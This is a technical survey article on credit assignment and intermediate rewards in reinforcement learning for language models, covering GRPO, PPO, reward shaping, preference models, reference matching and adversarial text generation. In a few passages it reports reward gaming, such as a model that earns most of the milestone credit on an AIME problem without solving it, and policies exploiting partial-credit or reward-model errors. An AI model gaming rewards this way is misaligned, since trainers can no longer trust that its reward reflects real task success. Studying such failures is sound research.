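# Intermediate rewards in reinforcement learning for language models, and why they are hard to obtain from preference data

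## Text generation as a sequence of decisions with one reward at the end

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that train a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers apply it to large language models that have already learned to predict text, mainly to bring responses closer to what people prefer and to make the models better at tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. In both cases the model usually writes a complete response and then gets a single number, the reward, for all of it. In mathematics, a short program compares the final answer with the known one, and the resulting number is called a verifiable reward. In preference training, the number comes from a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons to estimate how much people would like a response.

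A language model writes a response as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token is a decision, but the reward comes only after the last one. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of work up to July 2026, gives about 500 tokens for grade-school mathematics problems and an average of nearly 23,000 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on the AIME, a hard competition for school students. In the second case, a single reward has to cover nearly 23,000 decisions, and working out which of them caused the result is the problem of credit assignment. Intermediate rewards, which arrive before the end of the response, are one way to address this problem, but they can be hard to obtain. Some trainers have a reference answer, an expert's demonstration, a checking program or labels on individual steps. Preference training ordinarily starts with only judgements about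 which of two finished responses is better.

### Prefixes, tokens and values

Reinforcement learning describes behaviour as a chain of states and actions, and for text the translation is short. Take a prompt $x$ and a response made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. The state before token $t$ is the prefix $s_t = (x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$, meaning the prompt plus everything written so far. The action is the next token $y_t$. The policy $\pi$ is the language model, seen as a rule that gives every possible next token a probability. The next state follows with certainty, because it is the old prefix with one token appended. Chance enters only when the policy samples a token. (This changes once a model calls tools or browses the web, since an outside program then writes part of the next state. Zhang treats that setting as a separate and harder problem.)

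The reward in this process is zero at every token except the last. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the reward model's score if the response is complete and zero otherwise. Such a reward is called sparse, while a dense reward assigns a number to every token, step or passage.

The return from token $t$ onward is the sum of the rewards still to come, $G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$. Textbook reinforcement learning shrinks later rewards by a discount factor, but Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that virtually all implementations of preference training leave discounting out, because the grade applies to the whole response and there is no principled reason to give early tokens a smaller share. With no discounting and a single reward $R$ at the end, the return is $R$ at every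 position, so it does not distinguish one token from another.

The value of a prefix can. It is the expected return if policy $\pi$ completes the response from there:

$$V^{\pi}(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t\,\right]$$

For a mathematics problem graded 0 or 1, this is the policy's chance of getting the answer right. The advantage of a token is how much better it is than what the policy does on average at that prefix. Because appending a token has only one possible outcome, the advantage takes a simple form:

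$$A^{\pi}(s_t, y_t) = r_t + V^{\pi}(s_{t+1}) - V^{\pi}(s_t)$$

Suppose the policy succeeds 80% of the time from some prefix, but only 50% of the time after it writes the next token. That token has an advantage of −0.3, even if it looks reasonable. The value after the last token is zero because no reward remains. Summing the advantages over a whole response therefore cancels the intermediate values and leaves $R - V^{\pi}(s_1)$, the final reward minus its expected value given only the prompt. Values and advantages depend on the policy, and a stronger model might recover from the same token.

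### How the final reward reaches the tokens

Training moves the model's parameters $\theta$ along the gradient of the expected reward $J$:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes token $y_t$ more likely. The weight $\Psi_t$ sets the size and sign of the step in that direction, so the choice of $\Psi_t$ determines how credit is assigned to tokens. Lambert lists several valid choices, including the total reward, the return from token $t$ on, that return minus a baseline, and the advantage. With exact quantities, they all give the same gradient on average, but they differ in how noisy the estimate is when it is based on a limited number of responses. A baseline is any number that depends on the prefix but not on the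 token chosen. Subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged because the probabilities of all possible tokens must sum to one, so giving every token the same weight produces an average update of zero.

REINFORCE, the simplest of these algorithms, uses $R - b$ with some baseline $b$. In a common version for language models, $b$ is the average reward of the other responses sampled for the same prompt, and every token of a response gets the same weight. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, works in nearly the same way. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to one prompt, and every token of response $i$ gets

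$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Suppose the policy writes four responses to a problem and one is correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so every token of the correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and every token of the others gets −0.58. If the correct response spent 200 tokens on a wrong approach before recovering, those tokens also get +1.73. If a failed response made its only mistake in the last line, all the good reasoning before it still gets −0.58. *VeriGate* (2026) also notes that GRPO with outcome rewards has no explicit mechanism for crediting steps.

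Giving every token in a response the same weight can still discourage bad choices, because they appear more often in failed responses than in successful ones and so receive a negative weight on average over enough samples. The training signal is noisy, however, and the noise grows with the number of tokens that share one reward. Zhang calls the uniform weight a crude approximation that still works for shorter responses.

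Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) tries to give each token its own weight. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tested it on simulated robots and Atari games, and it later became the classic algorithm for preference training. Its best-known feature is clipping: once an update has made a token's probability more than, say, 20% higher or lower than it was when the policy sampled the response, the objective stops rewarding further movement in that direction. Clipping limits the size of an update and has little to do with credit. The credit comes from a second network, usually about as large as the policy, which learns to predict the value of every prefix. From its predictions $\hat V$ the algorithm computes one-step errors and adds them up with a decay factor $\lambda$:

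$$\delta_t = r_t + \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2 \delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\lambda = 0$, a token's weight is the change in predicted value across it plus any reward it earns, and with $\lambda = 1$, it is the final reward minus the predicted value of the prefix. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default. The final reward enters only the last error, and at this setting it is multiplied by $0.95^{200}$, or about 0.00004, when it reaches a token 200 places earlier, so that token's credit depends almost entirely on the value network.

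An inaccurate value network assigns credit inaccurately. *DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for dropping the value network in GRPO. When the reward model scores only the last token, it may be hard to train a value function that is accurate at every token, and a second large network takes up memory and computation. GRPO can still use intermediate rewards. *DeepSeekMath* describes a variant in which a model scores each reasoning step, and a token's weight is the sum of the normalised scores of all steps that end at or after that token.

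### Three meanings of "intermediate reward"

The phrase can refer to several quantities, which need not agree. It can mean an increase in a measured score, such as the number of unit tests that a half-written program passes. It can mean a change in the expected final result, which is the advantage as defined above. It can also mean a judgement of a single step on its own, such as whether a line of algebra is valid.

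In a hypothetical example, the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" and the reference solution is 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408. The measured score is the share of the reference's three results that have appeared so far. The policy's chance of success starts at 0.80 and changes as shown in the table.

| Step of the response | Share of reference results | Chance of success after the step | Step by itself |
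|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 24 = 24 × 24 − 7 × 24 | 0 | 0.60 | correct |
| Simpler: 17 × 20 = 340 | 1/3 | 0.85 | correct |
| 17 × 3 = 68 | 2/3 | 0.95 | wrong |
| 340 + 68 = 408 | 1 | 1.00 | correct |

The first line is a true identity, so a judge of individual steps approves it. The measured score does not change because the line matches nothing in the reference, and the expected result falls by 0.20 because the line leads to harder arithmetic than the problem needs. The third line is false, since 17 × 3 is 51, so the judge marks it down. But it contains 68, the number the solution needs, so the measured score and the chance of success both rise. GRPO would give all four lines the same weight.

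The choice among these depends on the trainer's purpose. Only the expected result follows directly from the final reward, so it also credits an error that happens to lead to a good result. Judging whether each step is correct catches that error, but doesn't catch correct steps that make no progress toward a solution. Lambert notes that the labels for process reward models, which are networks that score reasoning steps, show whether a step is correct but not necessarily whether the model is on the right path. Zhang likewise warns against merging predictive value, plausibility and causal contribution into one unspecified scalar called "credit".

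### Adding rewards without changing the goal

Extra rewards can pull a policy away from its task. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the case of a soccer-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball, and so may learn to touch it again and again rather than try to win. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of bonus that avoids this. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and add its change to the reward at each step. Without discounting the addition is

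$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Suppose a response has three tokens and a final reward of 1, and the potential is 0 for the prompt, 0.6 after the first token, 0.5 after the second and 0 once the response is complete. Adding the change in potential at each token (+0.6, −0.1 and −0.5) changes the token rewards from 0, 0 and 1 to 0.6, −0.1 and 0.5. The policy now gets a signal at every token, but the total is still 1 because the additions sum to zero. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) derives the general result that the new total is the old one plus the final potential minus the initial potential. The initial potential depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every response and does not favour any of them.

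A potential that remains at the end of a response can change which responses earn the most reward. The usual condition is therefore that the potential must be zero in every terminal state. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each transition subtracts the potential added by the one before it, but no transition follows the last one to subtract what it added. (Without discounting, any constant will do if all finished responses to a prompt share it.) For example, suppose a correct response earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the final potential adds 0.1 for every term that the response shares with a reference answer. A correct response with two such terms earns 1.2, but a wrong one with thirteen earns 1.3, so the policy will learn to repeat terms from the reference answer.

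For text, the guarantee depends entirely on this condition. A prefix contains its own history, so exactly one path leads to it. Any set of token rewards can therefore be written in potential-based form, with $\Phi$ of a prefix defined as the sum of the rewards added up to that point. Proving that a token reward is potential-based thus establishes very little about a language model until one has checked the potential's value on complete responses.

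*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that when the condition holds, even a badly wrong potential does not change the ranking of policies. The gain from shaping is also modest. With shaping, the return from token $t$ onward is $R - \Phi(s_t)$, so the potential acts as a baseline. If $\Phi$ equals the true value of each prefix, the shaped token rewards are exactly the advantages. But a method that gives every token the total reward of its response, as outcome-based GRPO does, gains nothing from shaping, because each total in the group shifts by the same amount and subtracting the group mean removes the shift.

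### Preference pairs, the reward model and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train on preferences. According to Lambert, OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in three steps. The developers first fine-tuned a model on roughly 10,000 examples of instructions and good responses. Annotators then ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the developers trained a reward model on every pair of responses in each ranking. Finally, they ran PPO on about 31,000 prompts, using the reward model to score the responses.

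A preference pair consists of two complete responses to one prompt, $y^c$ (chosen) and $y^r$ (rejected). To turn such pairs into scores, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one response is the logistic function of the difference in scores:

$$P(y^c \succ y^r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y^c) - r_\phi(x, y^r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

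The reward model $r_\phi$ is typically a language model with an extra layer that reads the network's internal state at the last token and outputs one number. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the annotators' actual choices:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y^c) - r_\phi(x, y^r)\big)$$

A response that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance. Scores of 2 and 1 give the same probability as scores of 102 and 101, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

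This loss depends only on rewards for whole responses. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, call this a mismatch in granularity, because people compare whole sequences while training acts on tokens. They start from the classical remedy, which replaces $r_\phi(x, y)$ with a sum of token rewards, but many different sets of token rewards fit the same comparisons equally well.

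In the last stage the policy maximises the reward model's score minus a penalty for moving away from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_\phi(x, y)\,\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ sets its price. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the motive: a policy that maximises the learned score alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The logarithm of a response's probability is a sum over its tokens, so the penalty splits naturally into token-sized pieces. In PPO training the reward at each token is then

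$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} \quad \text{for } t < T$$

and the last token gets its own piece of the penalty plus the score $r_\phi(x, y)$.

This is technically a dense reward, but its per-token terms are computed only from the probabilities of two language models, without any input from the reward model or the annotators. Suppose training has raised the probability of writing "408" after "17 × 24 =" from 0.3 to 0.6. The penalty for that token is $\beta \log 2$, or $0.69\beta$. It would be the same if training had raised the probability of the wrong answer "418" from 0.3 to 0.6. Chan and colleagues conclude that the penalty offers no information on how to improve the reward model's score and acts only as a regulariser. A PPO run can therefore have a different reward at each of a thousand tokens even though 999 of those rewards carry no information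 about the task.

Some algorithms, such as GRPO, leave the penalty out of the reward and add an estimate of the divergence to the loss instead. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that the plain log-ratio gives an unbiased gradient when added to the reward but amounts to no penalty when added to the loss. In the loss, its gradient at a sampled token is $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$, which averages to zero. This is also why subtracting a baseline from the reward doesn't bias the policy gradient. Many recipes for training on verifiable rewards now omit the penalty, according to Lambert, and they lose no task feedback by doing so.

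How much a trainer can know about an unfinished response thus depends on the supervision available.

| Supervision | What the trainer has | Information about an unfinished response |
|---|---|---|
| Reference or demonstration | A complete response that an expert wrote or approved | The expert's next token, as long as the prefix agrees with the expert's; after that, only the overlap with the reference |
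| Verifiable result | A program that grades finished responses | None directly, but the policy can complete the prefix many times, and the share of correct completions estimates its value |
| Step label | A judgement of each step | Whether the steps so far are sound, though not how likely the policy is to finish correctly |
| Preference pair | Two complete responses and a person's choice between them | None directly; the label orders two finished responses, and new completions of a prefix have no grade until a reward model predicts one |

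## Partial credit for matching a reference answer

A trainer who has a reference answer can reward an unfinished response for matching part of it. The response might contain two of the four results in a worked solution, or the opening words of an approved translation. A program or a second model can measure the agreement and turn each increase into a reward. These methods need a known good answer to the prompt the policy is working on. Preference pairs don't supply one, and reward functions learned from many demonstrations are meant to work without one for each new prompt.

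### From whole translations to single words

Long before preference training existed, machine translation researchers had reference answers and standard scores for comparing translations with them. BLEU measures how many of a translation's sequences of one to four words also occur in the reference, and penalises translations that are too short. ROUGE-2, common in summarisation, measures how many of the reference's word pairs the summary contains.

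Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained models directly on BLEU or ROUGE-2 scores. The usual method gave the model the opening words of the reference and taught it to predict the next one, so it never learned to continue from its own mistakes. An earlier remedy fed the model some of its own words during training but still took the target from the same position in the reference. In the paper's example, the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk". The fifth word of the reference is "walk", so the model learns to write "walk" twice. Ranzato and colleagues instead let the model finish its text, scored the result and applied REINFORCE. This removed the misplaced targets, but the reward was sparse.

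Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, computed the score $R$ on every prefix and used its increase as the reward:

$$r_t = R(y_1, \dots, y_t) - R(y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

This is potential-based shaping. The potential is the score of the prefix, except that it is zero for a complete translation, as the guarantee requires. A short prefix rarely shares a four-word sequence with the reference, so its BLEU score would usually be zero. To avoid this, they started all the counts at one. They also gave the value network the reference as an input, which is possible because they use that network only during training.

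The incremental reward raised validation BLEU slightly in German-English translation, from 22.61 to 23.16. Training the value network on complete returns, rather than on its own predictions one token later, had a much larger effect, lowering BLEU to 16.36.

### The best score still within reach

An increase in overlap shows what a prefix has matched so far, but a matching word can still lead the response somewhere bad. Sabour, Chan and Norouzi (2018), in *Optimal Completion Distillation for Sequence Learning*, scored each possible next token $a$ by the best final result that it leaves open:

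$$Q^*(s_t, a) = \max_{z}\ R\big(y^{\text{ref}}, [s_t, a, z]\big)$$

Here $z$ ranges over all possible continuations. This maximum is impractical to compute for most scores, but not for edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. In this case, $R$ is the negative of the edit distance.

The best reachable edit distance is $m$, the smallest distance between the prefix and any opening part of the reference, including the empty one and the whole. No continuation can finish with fewer than $m$ edits, because the prefix has to line up with some opening part of the reference and later edits can only add to the count. A continuation can achieve $m$ by copying the rest of the reference after the closest opening part. The best next tokens are therefore the ones that follow the closest opening parts. They have $Q^* = -m$,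 and every other token has $Q^* = -m - 1$.

Sabour and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a model that writes SATRAPY when the reference is SUNDAY. The table compares their measure with a reward for reducing the edit distance to the whole reference, which is what Bahdanau and colleagues' method would give if it used edit distance instead of BLEU.

| Prefix | Distance to SUNDAY | Reward for the decrease | Fewest edits still possible | Reward for the change in best score | Best next letter |
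|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 6 | | 0 | | S |
| S | 5 | +1 | 0 | 0 | U |
| SA | 4 | +1 | 1 | −1 | U or N |
| SAT | 4 | 0 | 2 | −1 | U, N or D |
| SATR | 5 | −1 | 3 | −1 | U, N, D or A |
| SATRA | 4 | +1 | 3 | 0 | Y |
| SATRAP | 4 | 0 | 4 | −1 | Y or stop |
| SATRAPY | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | stop |

The two rewards differ on the first A. The first reward gives +1, because SUNDAY contains an A and writing one brings the string closer to the reference. The second gives −1, because the model could still have written SUNDAY perfectly after S but can't after SA, so the best reachable score falls by one. The second A doesn't lower that score, because the model can follow it with Y and finish with three edits. Over the whole word, the first reward adds up to +2 and the second to −4. Each total is a constant minus the final distance of 4, so both rewards rank finished words in the same order and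 differ only in which letters they credit.

The change in best score is an advantage, but it is calculated as if the best possible policy completed the prefix. The advantage defined earlier is calculated with the current policy completing it. By best score, a prefix keeps its full value as long as a perfect continuation exists, even if the current policy would almost never produce it.

Sabour and colleagues sampled a transcript from the model and, at each position, trained the model to spread its probability equally over the best next tokens, rather than using these numbers in a policy gradient. On recordings of people reading the *Wall Street Journal*, the word error rate was 9.3%, compared with 10.6% for ordinary next-token training. On the easier of two test sets from LibriSpeech, another collection of read speech, it fell from 5.7% to 4.5%. When they trained a model only on its own samples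 but took each target from the same position in the reference, which is the mistake in the "walk" example, the word error rate was 35.6%.

This method suits speech recognition because a recording has essentially one correct transcript. Two correct solutions to a math problem, however, can differ in almost every token, and edit distance would count most of those differences as errors.

### Matching results instead of words

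In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) compare intermediate results rather than wording. For each problem, a language model reads one reference solution and lists its "reasoning points", usually 6 to 12 statements that a grader can judge with a yes or no. The model also draws a graph of which points are prerequisites for others. The last point, called the goal, is the final answer.

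One of their word problems asks for the number of adult animals in Beverly Forest and gives the relevant facts among many irrelevant ones. The reference has four points: Pine Ridge has 4 adult eagles, Beverly Forest has 8, the total for Beverly Forest is therefore 8, and the final answer is 8 in the required format. Each point is a prerequisite for the next.

During training, the policy writes a response and the trainer cuts it into segments, for example four chunks of equal length. After each segment, another language model reads everything written so far and decides which points it contains. The measure $\phi$ counts them, and each segment earns the increase:

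$$\phi(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big(\text{point } i \text{ is reached in } s\big), \qquad \hat r_k = \phi(s_k) - \phi(s_{k-1})$$

A policy may reach the answer by another route and never state some of these points. Fu and colleagues therefore add a rule, called shortcutting, that counts a point as reached once the response has reached all the points that depend on it. Suppose a response spends its first segment on irrelevant animals, states in the second that Beverly Forest has 8 eagles, makes no progress in the third, and gives the total and the final answer in the fourth. It never mentions the eagles in Pine Ridge. With the rule, the second segment earns 2, for the eagles in both forests, and the fourth earns 2, so the response earns 4. Without the rule, this correct response would earn only 3, the same as a response that worked out every quantity but gave no answer.

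This preserves the optimal policy, assuming at least one policy always reaches the goal. The segment rewards add up to $\phi$ at the end of the response, because $\phi$ starts at zero and the intermediate values cancel. Every point is a direct or indirect prerequisite of the goal, so a response that reaches the goal gets credit for all $n$ points, while one that misses it gets at most $n - 1$. The expected reward therefore reaches its maximum of $n$ only if the policy always reaches the goal, and such a policy also has the highest possible outcome reward.

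That guarantee is weaker than the one potential-based shaping gives. As Fu and colleagues note, their reward keeps the final potential for unsuccessful responses, so a failed response still earns some reward. This can change how imperfect policies rank. For example, on a problem with ten points, one policy might solve it half the time and otherwise reach no points, while another always reaches nine points but never the answer. The outcome reward favours the first policy, but point matching favours the second, with an average reward of 9 against 5. If the token limit is too short for any policy to finish, the best strategy under point matching is to collect as many points as possible.

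The guarantee also depends on the graph, and the published prompts don't fully enforce the condition it requires. The prompt for building graphs includes an instruction not to let a final answer make specific derivations redundant, and in its worked example one of the ten points gets no credit from any other. With such a graph, a correct answer reached by another route can score less than $n$. In most experiments Fu and colleagues also add the outcome reward, which favours correct answers regardless of the graph.

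Another limitation is that the grading prompt instructs the grader to check whether a result appears in the response and to ignore whether the reasoning behind it was sound. Point matching would therefore give credit for the 68 in "17 × 3 = 68", as the measured score did in the earlier multiplication example.

### Why the signal survives on long problems

Suppose a task consists of 20 independent subproblems and the policy solves each with probability 0.8. It solves 16 of them on average, but it solves all 20 in only $0.8^{20}$, or about 1.2%, of its attempts. If the reward is given only for solving everything, an attempt with 19 correct solutions gets the same zero reward as one with none. If GRPO samples 16 attempts per prompt, about 83% of the groups contain no success, so all their rewards are zero and they provide no learning signal.

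Fu and colleagues analyse this using the signal-to-noise ratio of the policy gradient, which is the size of the average update divided by its standard deviation. They assume that the policy solves each subproblem with probability $p$ once it has solved the prerequisites. The table shows how the ratio changes with the number of subproblems $n$, ignoring constant factors.

| Reward | Independent subproblems | Each subproblem needs the one before |
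|---|---|---|
| Sparse, for solving everything | $p^{n/2}$ | $p^{n/2}$ |
| Share of points reached, with equal weight on every token | $1/\sqrt{n}$ | $1/\sqrt{n}$ |
| Points reached in each turn, credited to that turn | $\sqrt{n}$ | constant |

The number of attempts needed to average out the noise grows with the inverse square of this ratio. Going from 20 independent subproblems to 40 at $p = 0.8$ multiplies that number by about 87 with the sparse reward, doubles it with the total share of points, and halves it with credit for each turn. The total share does worse than credit for each turn because the update for one subproblem also includes noise from all the others.

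In a chain, the policy solves only about four subproblems on average at $p = 0.8$, however many more follow, so extra length adds no signal. The worst case is when many points all depend on one that the policy rarely reaches. In that case, even credit for each turn has a ratio that falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

Some of the reduction in noise comes with bias. The estimator that Fu and colleagues analyse gives each turn credit only for the points reached in that turn. When subproblems form a chain, an early step also makes the later ones possible but gets no credit for them, so the average update is no longer the exact gradient of the total reward. This bias does not arise if the subproblems are independent.

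### What point matching achieved

Fu and colleagues tested the method on GSM-Infinite, which generates word problems of a chosen length. They trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model Qwen3-1.7B on 400 million tokens at each length and compared the share of problems it solved.

| Training reward | 8 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
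| Sparse outcome | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Likelihood of the reference solution | 82.8% | 12.6% | 9.8% |
| Points, with equal weight on every token | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Points, by segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

The likelihood reward, another way to use a reference, is the average probability per token that the policy gives to the reference solution after reasoning. This worked best on short problems, where credit by segment did slightly worse than the sparse reward. On problems with 24 operations, the policy trained with credit by segment solved about twice as many as a policy trained with any of the other rewards.

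With the points alone and no outcome reward, the result at 24 operations fell from 19.1% to 6.3%, below the result with the sparse reward and close to that of the base model. Fu and colleagues found that the outcome reward helps the policy learn to format its answer and finish within the token limit. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO normally does, also lowered the result, from 19.1% to 7.1%.

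They also collected 382 hard mathematics problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all 16 attempts but sometimes solved after reading the first ten paragraphs of a reference solution. With only the outcome reward, about 0.2% of the sampled responses were usable for training, compared with about 95% under point matching. They trained with a limit of 4,096 tokens and tested on these problems with four times that limit. GRPO stayed at the base model's 0.4% success rate, while point matching reached only 3.5%. With point matching, the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts was 14.8%, compared with 6.3% for a method that puts part of the reference solution in the prompt.

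Two variants show how much freedom the policy needs. Its success rate was only 0.04% when it had to reach the points in the same order as the reference, and 2.1% without shortcutting. With a training limit of 8,192 tokens, however, shortcutting made almost no difference (3.9% with it and 4.1% without). The policy trained at this longer limit also tended to guess an answer and stop early. Fu and colleagues suggest that it learned to do this because it had a chance of finishing within the limit, whereas at the shorter limit it never finished and could only earn points along the way.

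On a broader set of mathematics problems, point matching helped mostly on the training problems, where it solved 25.8% against GRPO's 20.3%. On held-out problems from the same source, it solved 45.9% against 44.1%. It did better than GRPO on the 2025 HMMT competition (37.9% against 35.4%) but worse on the 2025 AIME (53.5% against 56.0%). Its advantage is therefore clearest where the outcome reward gives almost no signal, and the evidence that it improves general mathematical ability is weak.

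### When a near miss earns almost as much as success

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, studied partial credit in a much simpler setting. They trained models to produce one film quote, which begins "life is like a box of chocolates". The sparse reward required the exact string and took off a little for extra text. The alternative used the edit distance $D$ between the response and the target:

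$$r = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{D}{\text{length of the longer string}}\right)$$

Clay and colleagues compute this reward once, on the finished response, although they call it dense. It gives failed responses partial credit but doesn't identify which tokens earned that credit.

Even so, training with edit distance taught a behaviour that training with the sparse reward mostly failed to teach. Qwen3-1.7B produced the quote in 0.48% of samples before training, in 10.0% after training with the sparse reward and in 48.8% after training with edit distance. When nearly every sample fails, the sparse reward gives all the failures the same score, but edit distance can still score the closest ones higher. The benefit depended on how often a model produced the quote before training. Qwen2-7B began at 3.5% and learned the quote almost perfectly with either reward, while Qwen3-8B never produced it in 10,000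 samples before training and stayed at zero with both rewards.

The order reversed when Clay and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on the quote, which raised its starting rate to 14.0%. The sparse reward then raised the rate to 98.7%, higher than edit distance did. They think this is probably because edit distance gives too little incentive to prefer the exact string over a close approximation. The arithmetic supports this. The target has 68 characters and spells "youre" without an apostrophe. A model that adds the apostrophe makes one error in 69 characters and earns 0.986. Removing it adds only 0.014 to that reward, whereas the sparse reward gives credit only for the exact string.

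A reward can keep that gap wide. For a problem from the 2025 AIME, Clay and colleagues had a language model check each response for five milestones, with weights rising from 0.05 to 0.25 and totaling 0.6. A correct answer earned 1 regardless of the milestones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem in 3.9% of attempts before training, 10.2% after training with the sparse reward and 92.2% after training with the milestones. They trained and tested on this one problem, so the result shows that partial credit can lead a policy to a rare solution, but not that it makes the policy better at mathematics. Another version of the model, which they had first trained to avoid the right answer, never solved the problem but learned to earn an average reward of about 0.6, nearly all the credit available to a wrong response.

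Xie, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Interleaved Reasoning for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, removed that option by giving wrong responses no partial credit. Their models state intermediate answers as they work, and a program checks these against known ones. Rewarding every correct intermediate answer lowered the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model over five benchmarks from 41.6% to 39.2%. They then gave the extra reward only if the final answer was correct, the format was valid and accuracy on the current training batch had not fallen noticeably below that on the previous one. Average benchmark accuracy rose to 47.8%, and to 50.1% when earlier intermediate answers earned more. But a model can earn this credit only on problems it sometimes solves, so the condition would remove the signal on problems like the 382 that Fu and colleagues collected, where nearly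 every attempt fails.

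## Reward functions learned from expert demonstrations

Comparing a response with a reference works only for prompts that have one. Inverse reinforcement learning avoids this limit by inferring a reward function from expert texts. The trainer looks for a function that gives these texts high scores, then uses it to score whatever the policy writes, including answers to prompts that no expert has answered. These methods treat every expert text as an example to imitate. The preferred response in a preference pair may not be good enough to imitate, since its label shows only that it was judged better than one alternative.

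### Telling real text from generated text

*SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) learned such a reward by adapting the generative adversarial network (GAN), a design from image generation. A generator network produces text, and a discriminator network, given both real and generated texts, estimates the probability $D$ that each is real. This probability becomes the generator's reward. The two networks train in turn, so the reward changes as the generator improves. The method needs real text, such as the 16,394 Chinese quatrains used in one experiment, but no prompts or paired answers.

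The discriminator can score only finished text. To get a weight for each token, Yu and colleagues had the generator complete the prefix $N$ times and averaged the scores:

$$\hat Q(s_t, y_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} D\big(y_1, \dots, y_t, z^{(n)}\big), \qquad z^{(n)} \sim \pi$$

This estimates the value of the prefix that ends in $y_t$. Estimating it for every prefix of a text with $T$ tokens takes about $N\,T(T-1)/2$ extra tokens. With 16 completions per prefix, that is 3,040 tokens for a 20-character poem and about 8 million for a response of 1,000 tokens. The estimates are also noisy. If the scores of single completions have a standard deviation of 0.4, the average of 16 has a standard error of 0.1, and the difference between two neighbouring prefixes has a standard error of 0.14. A single word often changes the expected score by less than that.

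More completions reduce the noise but require more computation, as *Improving Conditional Sequence Generative Adversarial Networks by Stepwise Evaluation* (2018) notes. *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (2017) describes a less compute-intensive option: also training the discriminator on unfinished text, which makes the discriminator less accurate.

Seventy experts on Chinese poetry judged 54% of SeqGAN's poems to be human-written, compared with 42% of poems from a model with ordinary next-token training and 60% of real poems. But SeqGAN needed a generator that was already fairly good. When Yu and colleagues cut the initial training short, the discriminator could confidently reject almost all of the generator's output, so nearly every word received the same low reward. *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018) later found that ordinary next-token training reliably beat text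 GANs when the comparison covered both quality and diversity.

### Rewards for single words

Guo, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Long Text Generation via Adversarial Training with Leaked Information*, gave the generator access to the discriminator's internal features, a vector $f_t$ that describes the text so far. In their system, LeakGAN, a module called the Manager turns these features into a goal $g_t$, which is a direction for the features to move in. A second module, the Worker, chooses the words and earns a reward for following the recent goals:

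$$r_t = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} \cos\big(f_t - f_{t-i},\ g_{t-i}\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when the features have moved exactly in the direction of the goal and −1 when they have moved in the opposite direction. The Worker therefore gets a dense reward without any sampled completions. But the Manager still has to learn which directions lead to a high final score, which Guo and colleagues estimate by sampling completions, as in SeqGAN.

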